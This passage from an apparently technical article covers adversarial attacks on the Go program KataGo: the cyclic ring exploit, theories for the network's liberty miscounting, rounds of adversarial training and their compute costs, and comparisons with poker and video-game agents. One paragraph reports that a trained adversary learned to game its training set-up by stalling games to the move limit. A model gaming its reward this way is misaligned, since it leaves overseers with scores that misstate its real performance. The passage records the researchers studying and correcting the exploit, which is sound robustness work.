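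Joining the two ends of the line makes a ring. After 20 layers, each report has gone all the way round, so the same stone receives a total of 3 from each direction and its estimate is 6. The reports keep circulating, and after 40 layers the estimate is 12. If the enemy stones around the ring have five liberties, the ring will run out first because it has only three. A program that counted 12 would calculate that the ring wins the fight easily, so it would not defend it.

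To avoid double counting, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring a total had already passed through. Wu expects this to take more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. The simple rule works in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training does little to replace it. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no problem, because a few layers can recognise them directly and they appear often in training.

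All of this is conjecture. Wu inferred it from how convolutional networks work and from KataGo's mistakes, without tracing the calculation inside the network. He was over 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data is the main reason, even if the details are wrong.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions, as Wang and colleagues did. When he opened a ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's errors went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. The essay had expressed doubt about the hypothesis because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his hypothesis, since KataGo handles such liberties well until a large ring is present.

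A more serious difficulty is that KataGo's network doesn't have to count liberties from scratch. Wang and colleagues mention that ordinary code counts them and includes the result in the network's input, a fix for earlier mistakes with very large groups. It is therefore unclear why the network would miscount.

One possible answer comes from a discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero works internally. A contributor observes that expert players care about "fighting liberties", a loosely defined idea that differs from the raw number of liberties. For example, a liberty is worth more if the opponent has to play a preparatory move before filling it. The network must learn to estimate this, and the contributor suspects that it learns "a pile of hacks and heuristics that don't always work". Such an estimate could go wrong around a loop. But this answer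 makes Wu's hypothesis harder to test, because nobody can say exactly what the correct count should be.

The simplest version of the hypothesis also doesn't explain every mistake. Wang and colleagues show KataGo misjudging a ring with one stone missing, even though a running total should stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats stones that can easily connect as already connected, as human players often do.

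### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect of rings on KataGo's activations. They compared pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken or incomplete one. They built one pair by hand, took another from the human game mentioned above, and based a third on a game against the adversary in which the ring was safe. As a control, they used a pair whose small difference did not affect the ring, which was already broken on both boards. They ran the network on each board without search.

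The clearest differences appeared at layer 26, a little over halfway through the network. In two or three of its 256 channels, the activations differed across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable differences. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs but not in the control, and they stood out less strongly where the ring was safe.

The researchers then kept the board fixed and compared different versions of KataGo. A later version that had trained on ring positions differed from the attacked network in the same channels. Across nine versions, the two with this training differed from the attacked network much more than the others did. The most recent version began to diverge gradually after layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layers 16 to 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the error may begin before layer 26 and only be clearest there.

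These results show that the network reacts to whether the ring is complete, but they don't show that it counts liberties twice. The channels at layer 26 might instead reflect which player the network predicts will win. Breaking a doomed ring changes that prediction sharply, while breaking a safe ring should change it less, so channels that track the prediction would produce much the same pattern. Altering the channels directly would be a better test. If KataGo then evaluated rings correctly, and played as well as before in other positions, that would indicate that the channels help cause the mistake.

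Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the comments on *Go has been un-solved* that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress. Du still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* recommends starting with eyes instead of liberties. An eye is either there or not, and the network only needs to count to two, so there are fewer patterns to tell apart.

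### A Go program without convolutions

ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo all use convolutional networks, so convolutions were an obvious possible cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. Transformers use attention, which lets every part of the input exchange information with every other part within one layer, so information about a ring does not have to travel around it stone by stone. Before the experiment, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

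The transformer had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, under 3% of the compute that Tseng and colleagues attribute to KataGo. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness by copying a convolutional program.

The project's web page *Vision transformer* gives the program, at 32,768 visits, an estimated rating of 3,877, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it played three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, then lost to Ryan Li after going wrong in the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening pattern that had also troubled earlier Go programs. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch, which the program won by 4 points. KataGo no longer has this problem because its developers trained it on hand-made examples of the opening.

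Tseng and colleagues then trained the original cyclic adversary further against the transformer. The new adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the transformer captured the adversary's stones inside the ring at move 255. The adversary built a new group in the same space and captured the whole ring 80 moves later. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack.

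Even the original adversary, without extra training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer plays well below its best at that setting, but the adversary is still too weak to have won those games by ordinary play, as was also the case with its wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The experiment shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, though convolutions may still contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a network that combined convolutions with transformer layers handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. A faulty counting rule also remains a possible explanation, because a transformer can learn a bad shortcut too. Attention gives a transformer a more direct way to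 compare distant stones, but it may never learn to use attention for rings.

Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly. Their transformer was weaker than KataGo when both used the same amount of computation during play. Because the new adversary started from one that already built rings, its success doesn't show that rings are the transformer's worst weakness.

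Much stronger transformers now exist. In the summer of 2026, *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, announced that KataGo had released transformer networks and claimed "fewer misreads in complicated fights" for the same number of playouts. Good results on ring positions would still be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training has included such positions since December 2022. A fair comparison would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games, with no added ring positions.

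### Could enough search correct the network?

In full games, KataGo loses less often to the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but this doesn't necessarily mean it judges rings better. Extra search makes its moves harder to predict and may lead it to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo in that case to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one.

Pelrine's ten test positions, taken from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, avoid both problems. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The researchers then recorded whether KataGo ranked a winning move first at each level of search. They repeated the test on six positions with short traps, in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake.

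| KataGo's visits | Winning move in the ten main positions | Winning move in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo still hadn't solved two main positions. In one it chose a move that only postponed the decision, and in the other it chose a losing move. In the last short trap, it still missed the right move at 1 million visits but found it at 2.5 million.

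More search can help a lot, but even a billion visits fixed none of the five positions from games KataGo had lost using 1 million visits. The ten main positions came from games against an older adversary, which had trained only against KataGo searches of at most 256 visits. The finished adversary's longer traps probably explain much of the difference between the two sets.

Even a billion visits may not be enough to detect that a ring is doomed, because the search has to follow the fight until the capture, or at least until the network's estimate changes. If the search examined the same number of moves on every turn, a billion positions would cover about 13 moves per turn to a depth of eight, since $13^8$ is about 816 million, while 200 or more moves may be legal. The real search is much less even and follows some lines far deeper, but it relies on the network to choose those lines. If the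 network rates the ring as safe, the search will give few visits to moves that threaten or save it.

Unlimited search would eventually correct any mistake the network makes. Limited search therefore explains why the network's error affects KataGo's moves, but not why the network makes that error.

### Why self-play might leave the error in place

Self-play might seem likely to find such a weakness, because each player gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. Among the idealised forms that provably converge to an equilibrium, the classic example is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951. In each round, a player adds a best response to the average of all earlier play:

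$$\bar{\pi}_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar{\pi}_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,b(\bar{\pi}_t)$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_t$ is the average policy after $t$ rounds, and $b(\bar{\pi}_t)$ is a best response to it. The table shows what happens in rock-paper-scissors if the first throw is rock. When two responses are equally good, the player chooses the one it has used less.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What a best response earns per round |
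|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0.17 |

The individual throws still go from rock to paper to scissors, but their average becomes harder to exploit and approaches one third of each.

KataGo's training differs from this ideal in two ways. It doesn't play against an average of all its past policies. More importantly for rings, it never computes a true best response, but instead makes small improvements to one network, using games in which that network plays both sides.

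Suppose this network wrongly rates a certain kind of ring as safe. A true best response would surround and capture it. In self-play, however, the attacker uses the same network, so it also rates the ring as safe and is unlikely to attack it. The defender can then ignore the danger without losing the ring. The game ends as the network predicted, and the result goes into the training data as evidence that the ring was safe. Victim-play breaks this pattern because the adversary doesn't share KataGo's network.

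Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and get stuck in a local equilibrium. They argue this mostly by elimination, since programs with different architectures share the weakness and have AlphaZero-style training in common. But the programs are also all deep neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues accept that deep learning in general might be to blame. The superhuman open-source Go programs all use AlphaZero-style training, so researchers have no equally strong program trained in another way to compare them with.

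Self-play and a faulty rule for judging groups could also reinforce each other. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* imagines a network that can't learn to recognise rings in general. When its opponent builds rings in the top left corner, the network learns to be careful there. When the opponent moves to the top right, the network learns to be careful in that corner but forgets about the first. This cycle could continue around the four corners forever. A better opponent would not be enough to fix such a network, because each defeat teaches it about only one corner.

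## Can the weakness be trained away?

KataGo has learned to resist every adversary it has trained against, and it goes on beating them afterwards. But each time, researchers have trained a new adversary that beats the hardened version. These new adversaries mostly build rings of stones of a slightly different kind.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo plays on from these positions against itself, as in any other training game, without being told the right moves. Go players online kept finding new kinds of ring that fooled KataGo. As the developers added them, the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

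The original cyclic adversary stopped winning after KataGo began adversarial training. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks, which had gone through more than twice as much adversarial training.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
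|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | "Continuous" cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift adversary | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 75% |
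| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |

The continuous adversary is so named because the researchers kept switching its training to KataGo's latest network. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the games of this adversary and the gift adversary to the training set, and by May both attacks had almost completely stopped working. The researchers then needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to produce the big adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings.

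The defense had some effect. The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect it did so because fewer kinds of ring still worked. But its 27% win rate at 65,536 visits understated how weak the December network was. The big adversary, which had never trained against that network, won 35% of games against it at the same number of visits.

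Pelrine also learned to beat the December network by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes how he copied the continuous attack against KataGo with 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts. In the failed games, he had built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo responded to the danger in time. He won by disguising his last threat to the ring as a threat to cut off a tail of stones attached to it. The move was natural and valuable, and it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail and still had one more chance to save the ring, but it played elsewhere. The big attack was easier to copy, and Pelrine won with it on his third try, against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

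### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, hoping it would learn a different attack. Without using rings, it learned to get KataGo to give away two stones that bring a dead group back to life.

The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position. The simplest version needs three points in a row. Adversary stones enclose points 1 and 2, and KataGo's stones enclose point 3. KataGo already has a stone on point 2, and the other two points are empty.

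| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty | KataGo |
| KataGo adds a stone | KataGo | KataGo | Empty | Adversary |
| The adversary captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary | KataGo |
| KataGo recaptures on point 2 | Empty | KataGo | Empty | Adversary |

The last row is the same board as the first, so KataGo's recapture is illegal under "positional" superko, which compares only the stones. ("Situational" superko also takes into account whose turn it is, and would allow the recapture.) KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary takes point 2. Point 1 is now an eye, and the adversary's group is alive if it has another.

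KataGo could recapture legally if it first made a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer, because the board would then be different. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

A human would avoid this by playing on point 3, which connects the stone on point 2 to safety. The gift would be strange even without superko, because recapturing would only restore the board KataGo started with. KataGo's network does receive an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but only for the current position. When KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away.

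In one game against KataGo with 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for a large dead group at the top. KataGo offered the two stones again at move 344, and three moves later the group was alive. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

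More search makes the gift attack much less effective. Pelrine succeeded in copying it only when KataGo used a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right positions, but KataGo never offered the gift.

The newer training may not have caused the vulnerability to this attack, since KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions the attack produces. Nobody had noticed, presumably because nobody had trained an adversary that relied on those positions.

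The adversary exploited the training set-up before it learned the gift attack. Training games on a full-size board stopped at 900 moves, and the program scored the position at that point. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit with ko fights, and the researchers worried that it was learning to stall in positions it would have lost if play had continued. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. When they made the penalty worse than the heaviest possible defeat, the share fell to zero.

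### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers added new positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this process, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks. They took the KataGo network that the original cyclic adversary had beaten and trained it against that adversary. They then trained the adversary against the hardened network, and continued alternating for nine rounds.

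In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The network learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. Self-play therefore supplied about

$$\frac{2 \times 82}{2 \times 82 + 18} \approx 90\%$$

of the new training data. In earlier trials, a self-play share of 80% or less had often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, and a share of 95% or more had slowed its progress against the adversary.

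In each round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, although it rarely reached 100%. With 16 visits or more, it also usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because the games from every previous round stayed in its training data.

In response, the adversaries used new kinds of ring. One put a very large group inside the ring, others used a small one, and two built the inside group around ko fights. Tseng and colleagues judge that anyone who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

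The researchers then tested the final version of KataGo against the ninth adversary, which it had not been trained against, and two adversaries trained outside the training loop.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stalling adversary | 512 | 91% |
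| Stalling adversary | 4,096 | 5% |

The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in "atari", meaning that KataGo can capture them on its next move. It also gets KataGo to build a ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is a normally secure shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner plays on the other and stays connected. The adversary then threatens to split one of these joints, and KataGo connects it when it could have captured some of the stones in atari instead. Connecting fills the ring's second-to-last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

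The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could win on komi by passing in reply to the first pass, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this.

The defense can fail even when KataGo searches a great deal. The ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against KataGo searches of at most 512. Some rings therefore still fool KataGo at high search, but the atari and stalling adversaries had not found them. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on the experiment, describes the final version as easy to attack until it uses a lot of search. An 81% loss rate at 512 visits is a serious failure, because that much search already makes KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents.

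Those two might have found them with more training. Both had stopped improving by the end, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before its breakthrough. Tseng and colleagues suspect that success depends heavily on where an adversary starts and which opponents it faces during training. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary got stuck and won few games even against KataGo with 16 visits. The ninth adversary later beat the same versions of KataGo, so those versions were less robust than they had seemed.

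The hardened program also became weaker at ordinary play. The network it had started from won 66% of their games when each used 4,096 visits.

### What attack and defense cost

Over the nine rounds, training the defenses took 282 V100 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each round of defense took 8 to 85 GPU-days, and each round of attack took 238 to 1,195.

These figures make the defender's position look better than it is, because a defender who wants to train against attacks has to find them first and needs compute for both. An outside attacker needs only one attack that works. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days in total, about 5% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues attribute to the final version of KataGo. The larger figure includes KataGo's original training and all the attacks used to harden it. The ninth adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26%,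 including all the adversaries before it.

Training KataGo to resist a fixed attack takes little compute because a frozen adversary uses much the same trick in every game. KataGo quickly collects thousands of examples of similar rings together with the correct result, and the adversary doesn't adapt to avoid the positions that KataGo has learned to judge correctly. Finding a new attack is slow because the adversary has to discover it by trial and error, in compute-heavy games against an opponent that searches.

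The new attack also exploits whatever the last defense failed to cover. If KataGo had learned a general rule for counting a ring's liberties, the changes between rounds would not have mattered. Wu describes the difficulty of learning such a rule in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. When two groups race to capture each other, the result can depend on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes, any ko between them, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Each factor multiplies the number of cases. Wu says a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

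The average attack in the nine rounds took about 570 GPU-days. The compute used for KataGo's original training would be enough for about 38 more attacks of that size. Nobody knows whether 38 would be enough to fix the weakness, or whether later attacks would need more compute as the easy ones ran out. The results give some reason for hope, because the hardened networks kept what they had learned. If the number of really different rings is limited, repeated training could eventually cover them.

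Tseng and colleagues therefore propose looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which changes the activations inside a network directly until it makes a mistake, then trains the network to withstand such changes. A defender can do this efficiently because, unlike the gray-box attacker, they have the weights and can compute gradients. But some of these changes may not correspond to anything an opponent could produce on a Go board. Nobody has shown that latent adversarial training would stop the cyclic attack.

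### Training against a population

KataGo faced one new adversary at a time in the nine rounds. Other training methods keep a whole population of opponents.

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO keeps every policy it has trained and records how each does against each of the others. From this table it works out an equilibrium mixture, in which policy $\pi_j$ has probability $\sigma_j$. It then trains a new policy against the mixture:

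$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \, v(\pi, \pi_j)$$

Here $v$ is the average payoff, as before, and $k$ is the number of policies so far. The new policy joins the population and the process repeats.

Suppose a population of rock-paper-scissors strategies contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", so paper joins. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once scissors joins, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response earns more than zero against this mixture, so the process can stop. Keeping rock in the population prevents the endless cycle of simple self-play.

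For Go, finding the best responses is the step that takes the most compute, since each one would require something like the victim-play runs described above. If a run got stuck, the population would lack the strategy that run should have found. The guarantee that PSRO reaches an equilibrium assumes exact best responses, which nobody can compute for Go.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, trained in a similar but less formal way. Its "league" included main agents, meant to become strong players, and exploiters, meant to expose weaknesses. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, while others trained against the whole league. The main agents also played against exploiters and older versions of themselves, which rewarded them for fixing weaknesses and retaining the fixes. An exploiter is similar to an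 adversary trained by victim-play, except that its target keeps learning.

In 2022, Czempin and Gleave directly tested population training as a defense against adversarial policies. They trained victims against varied groups of opponents in two simple simulated games, then trained new adversaries against those victims. The adversaries needed more training to win than they did against victims from ordinary self-play, and larger populations gave more protection. This is encouraging, but the games were far simpler than Go, and the defense only made attacks harder, as Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds did.

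### Training towards an equilibrium

Another approach is to aim for an equilibrium from the start, since a policy with zero exploitability would have no weakness for an adversary to find. The best-known method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), comes from poker research. Libratus used a form of it to beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017.

CFR keeps a record of regret, meaning how much more a player would have earned by choosing each action instead of the one it took. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If $R(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$, the probability of choosing it is

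$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

Suppose a player throws scissors and loses to rock. Paper would have scored 1 instead of −1, so its regret is 2. Rock would have scored 0, so its regret is 1. In the next round, the player throws paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3. CFR does this at every decision point in a game, weighting the regrets by how likely the opponent's moves and chance are to lead to that point. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the policies used approaches an equilibrium.

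Go has far too many positions to keep such a record for each. But size alone need not rule out an equilibrium-seeking method, as DeepNash, a 2022 program for the board game *Stratego*, shows. According to Tseng and colleagues, the game tree of *Stratego* is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. DeepNash trains a neural network by self-play, but it adjusts the rewards to penalize a player for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty reduces the cycling seen in ordinary self-play and lets the two players settle on a policy. That policy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence leads to an equilibrium.

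PATROL, a training method that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses equilibrium to offer a provable defense against adversarial policies in two-player games. At an equilibrium, an agent's worst possible result is as good as it can be, so a proof that training reaches an equilibrium would limit what any adversary could achieve. Such proofs depend on assumptions about how well training works, so the practical test for a network of KataGo's size would still be to train new adversaries against it.

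How much these methods would help Go programs depends on why KataGo misjudges rings. If the main cause is that opponents in self-play never exploit the mistake, better opponents or training dynamics should expose it. If deep networks tend to learn faulty shortcuts for rare shapes, an equilibrium-seeking program could learn the same shortcut. CFR and DeepNash were also designed for games with hidden information, in which players have to randomise their actions. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a perfect player would not need to randomise.

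### A victim that keeps learning

Every attack described so far relies on a victim that stays fixed while the adversary learns to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim update during that time. They also mention "stateful" defenses, which in image recognition record the queries a system receives and look for signs that someone is building an attack.

A Go server could use both ideas by flagging accounts that keep setting up rings and training the program on its losses overnight. Because defending against a known attack took as little as 8 GPU-days, the attacker might win only a handful of games before needing a new attack.

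This defense would not protect a program that anyone can download. An attacker could freeze a private copy, train against it for as long as necessary, and use the resulting attack against the public version. The defense would limit how often an attack worked but would not prevent the first win. That may be good enough for a Go server, but not for a system where a single failure could do great harm.

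### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve at ordinary Go. According to the project's training page, it has trained on more than 95 million games from volunteers' computers in a run that began in November 2020. In April 2026, the project released a large network with 40 blocks and 768 channels, trained by outside contributors, and began using it for self-play. The new network became KataGo's highest-rated.

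Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks. According to the training page, the games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of them are trained to play good Go, so the ratings do not measure resistance to an adversary. The strongest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and has 18 blocks. They used this design because their attack software did not support the larger 28-block networks that KataGo had begun to release that month.

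KataGo's 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list a much faster training method and experimental support for training transformers, which led to the transformer networks of that summer. An optional feature from October 2025 stores a good move that the search first missed during game analysis. If the user then steps back to an earlier position, the search is far more likely to find the move. This helps with known blind spots but does not change the network.

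Wu said in an interview with Go Magic that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still regards the research problem as unsolved, and expects that a large enough ring with the right combination of other factors will fool the network.

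## Do other strong game agents have similar weaknesses?

Researchers have exploited trained agents in poker, fighting games, simulated football and a cooperative cooking game, and they have beaten a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero at Go. Most of these victims were much weaker than KataGo, and some of the attackers had abilities that no player has. The AlphaZero result is the most similar to the cyclic attack. The AlphaZero work grew out of poker research, where people had been measuring exploitability for years.

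### Measuring exploitability in poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, is simple enough that computing exact best responses is barely feasible, and researchers were doing so by 2011. The no-limit version lets players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points to about $10^{160}$ and makes computing an exact best response infeasible. Lisý and Bowling therefore proposed local best response, an attack that takes little compute. Timbers and colleagues describe it as a short search combined with exact knowledge of what the opponent may be holding.

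The attack can have this knowledge because poker hides so little. An opponent's two private cards form one of at most 1,326 combinations. Someone who has the program's strategy can look up how likely it was to make its last move with each of them, then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$ before the move, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the program makes move $a$ with that hand.

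Suppose a program has a strong hand 20% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. It bets with every strong hand and half of its weak ones. Out of 100 hands, it bets with 20 strong hands and bluffs with 40 weak ones, so two bets in three are bluffs. If there are 100 chips in the pot and the program bets another 100, an opponent who can beat only the weak hands will win 200 chips two times in three by calling and lose 100 the rest of the time. Calling earns 100 chips on average, while folding earns nothing. If the program had bluffed with only an eighth of its weak hands, one bet in three would have been a bluff and calling would have earned nothing on average.

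Local best response makes this kind of calculation at every turn. To value a move, it usually assumes that both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand. This assumption is crude, but the attack's average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability. The bound is in chips, so it distinguishes small weaknesses from severe ones, which a lost game of Go does not.

The tightness of the bound depends heavily on which bets the attack may consider. Timbers and colleagues cite attacks on a single fixed strategy that made it lose between 496 and 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, so the strategy looks better than always folding in one setting and five times worse in another. The higher figure is the informative one because both are lower bounds.

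In another case, the attack's results ranged from losing 867 to winning 46. Exploitability can't be negative, so a loss means the attack failed to find whatever weakness there is, not that the victim is sound.

### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues' approximate best response method replaces the check-or-call assumption with a value network trained against the frozen victim. Before each pass through the search tree, it samples the opponent's hidden cards from the exact distribution. It then uses the victim's own policy to choose the victim's moves, as the adversaries did against KataGo. Those adversaries didn't need the sampling step because Go has no hidden cards.

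They first tested the method on simple strategies for limit hold'em poker, where they could compare it with the exact best response. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a big blind, summed over both seats.

| Victim's strategy | Local best response | Approximate best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
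| Random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better than the learned attack against a player who always calls, because its crude assumption is correct in that case. Against random play, it wins only 65% of the available winnings, while the learned attack wins 90%. The test is reassuring, but both of these players are about as easy to exploit as possible.

In Go, the method won 90% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional. It may have been superhuman, but this is less certain than for KataGo with 4,096 visits or more.

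It is also less clear that the attacker was a bad Go player. Timbers and colleagues generally trained their attackers for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth as many as in the AlphaZero setup they adapted, which suggests that the attackers learned a specialised exploit. But each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips just to play the games. Games against amateurs, like those that showed the cyclic adversary was a weak player, would help to settle this.

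The method needs the victim's probability for each move. If an attacker can see only the moves, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the victim. A poor imitation would weaken the attack, but any games the attacker won would still count towards the lower bound.

### Other ways to make a Go program blunder

Neural Go programs had known blind spots before anyone trained an adversary against them. In 2016, the professional Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, after playing an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. Later programs often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board by threatening to capture it on every move. A single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes.

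KataGo's input marks the stones that a ladder can capture, and Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's improvements protect it from some of these older weaknesses. Ladders and rings both require a program to combine information from distant parts of the board, but ladders come up often in ordinary games, so human opponents exposed the problem without anyone having to train an adversary.

Lan and colleagues added two moves to the board that hardly changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances at 800 visits, but made it play badly at fewer than 50 visits. A couple of nearly irrelevant stones can therefore cause the network to make mistakes, although no player could place stones for both sides in a real game.

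*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) gives the attacker even more control by letting it delete some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses, always leaving at least one. In a small poker game with a 40-card deck, an attacker that learned which moves to delete raised the victim's average loss from 0.09 to 3.00 per hand, compared with 0.63 for random deletions. Any player will do worse if its opponent can remove its best moves, so the useful finding is how much the choice of deletions matters. The experiment provides little evidence about what an opponent could achieve through its own moves alone.

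### Video games

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It then played 7,257 competitive games against teams from the public over a few days and lost only 42. Human players therefore found it very hard to exploit, at least in the restricted version of the game it played.

But a few days of public play is a weak substitute for training an adversary. The teams that faced OpenAI Five could not practise against a private copy. Their results are good evidence of the program's ordinary strength but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in the worst case.

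The *Street Fighter* experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, which trained an exploiter against each frozen agent, comes closer to a proper test. The experiment first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024), which introduced a set of fighting games for testing competitive agents. The victims were the highest-rated agent from each of five two-player training methods and an agent trained only against the game's built-in computer opponent.

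The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their games. The agent trained in an AlphaStar-style league lost 94% of its games, even though it had practised against exploiters throughout its training, compared with 99% for the agent that had faced only the built-in opponent. Population training therefore helped a little, but not nearly enough to make an agent safe.

Human players also beat the agents "rather consistently" by defending and throwing in well-timed low kicks, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, though it gives no win rates. This suggests that the agents had simple weaknesses that people could exploit without much skill, but it doesn't show whether the trained exploiters used the same trick. The agents were also not especially strong, since the built-in opponent could beat most of the top agents from the five methods.

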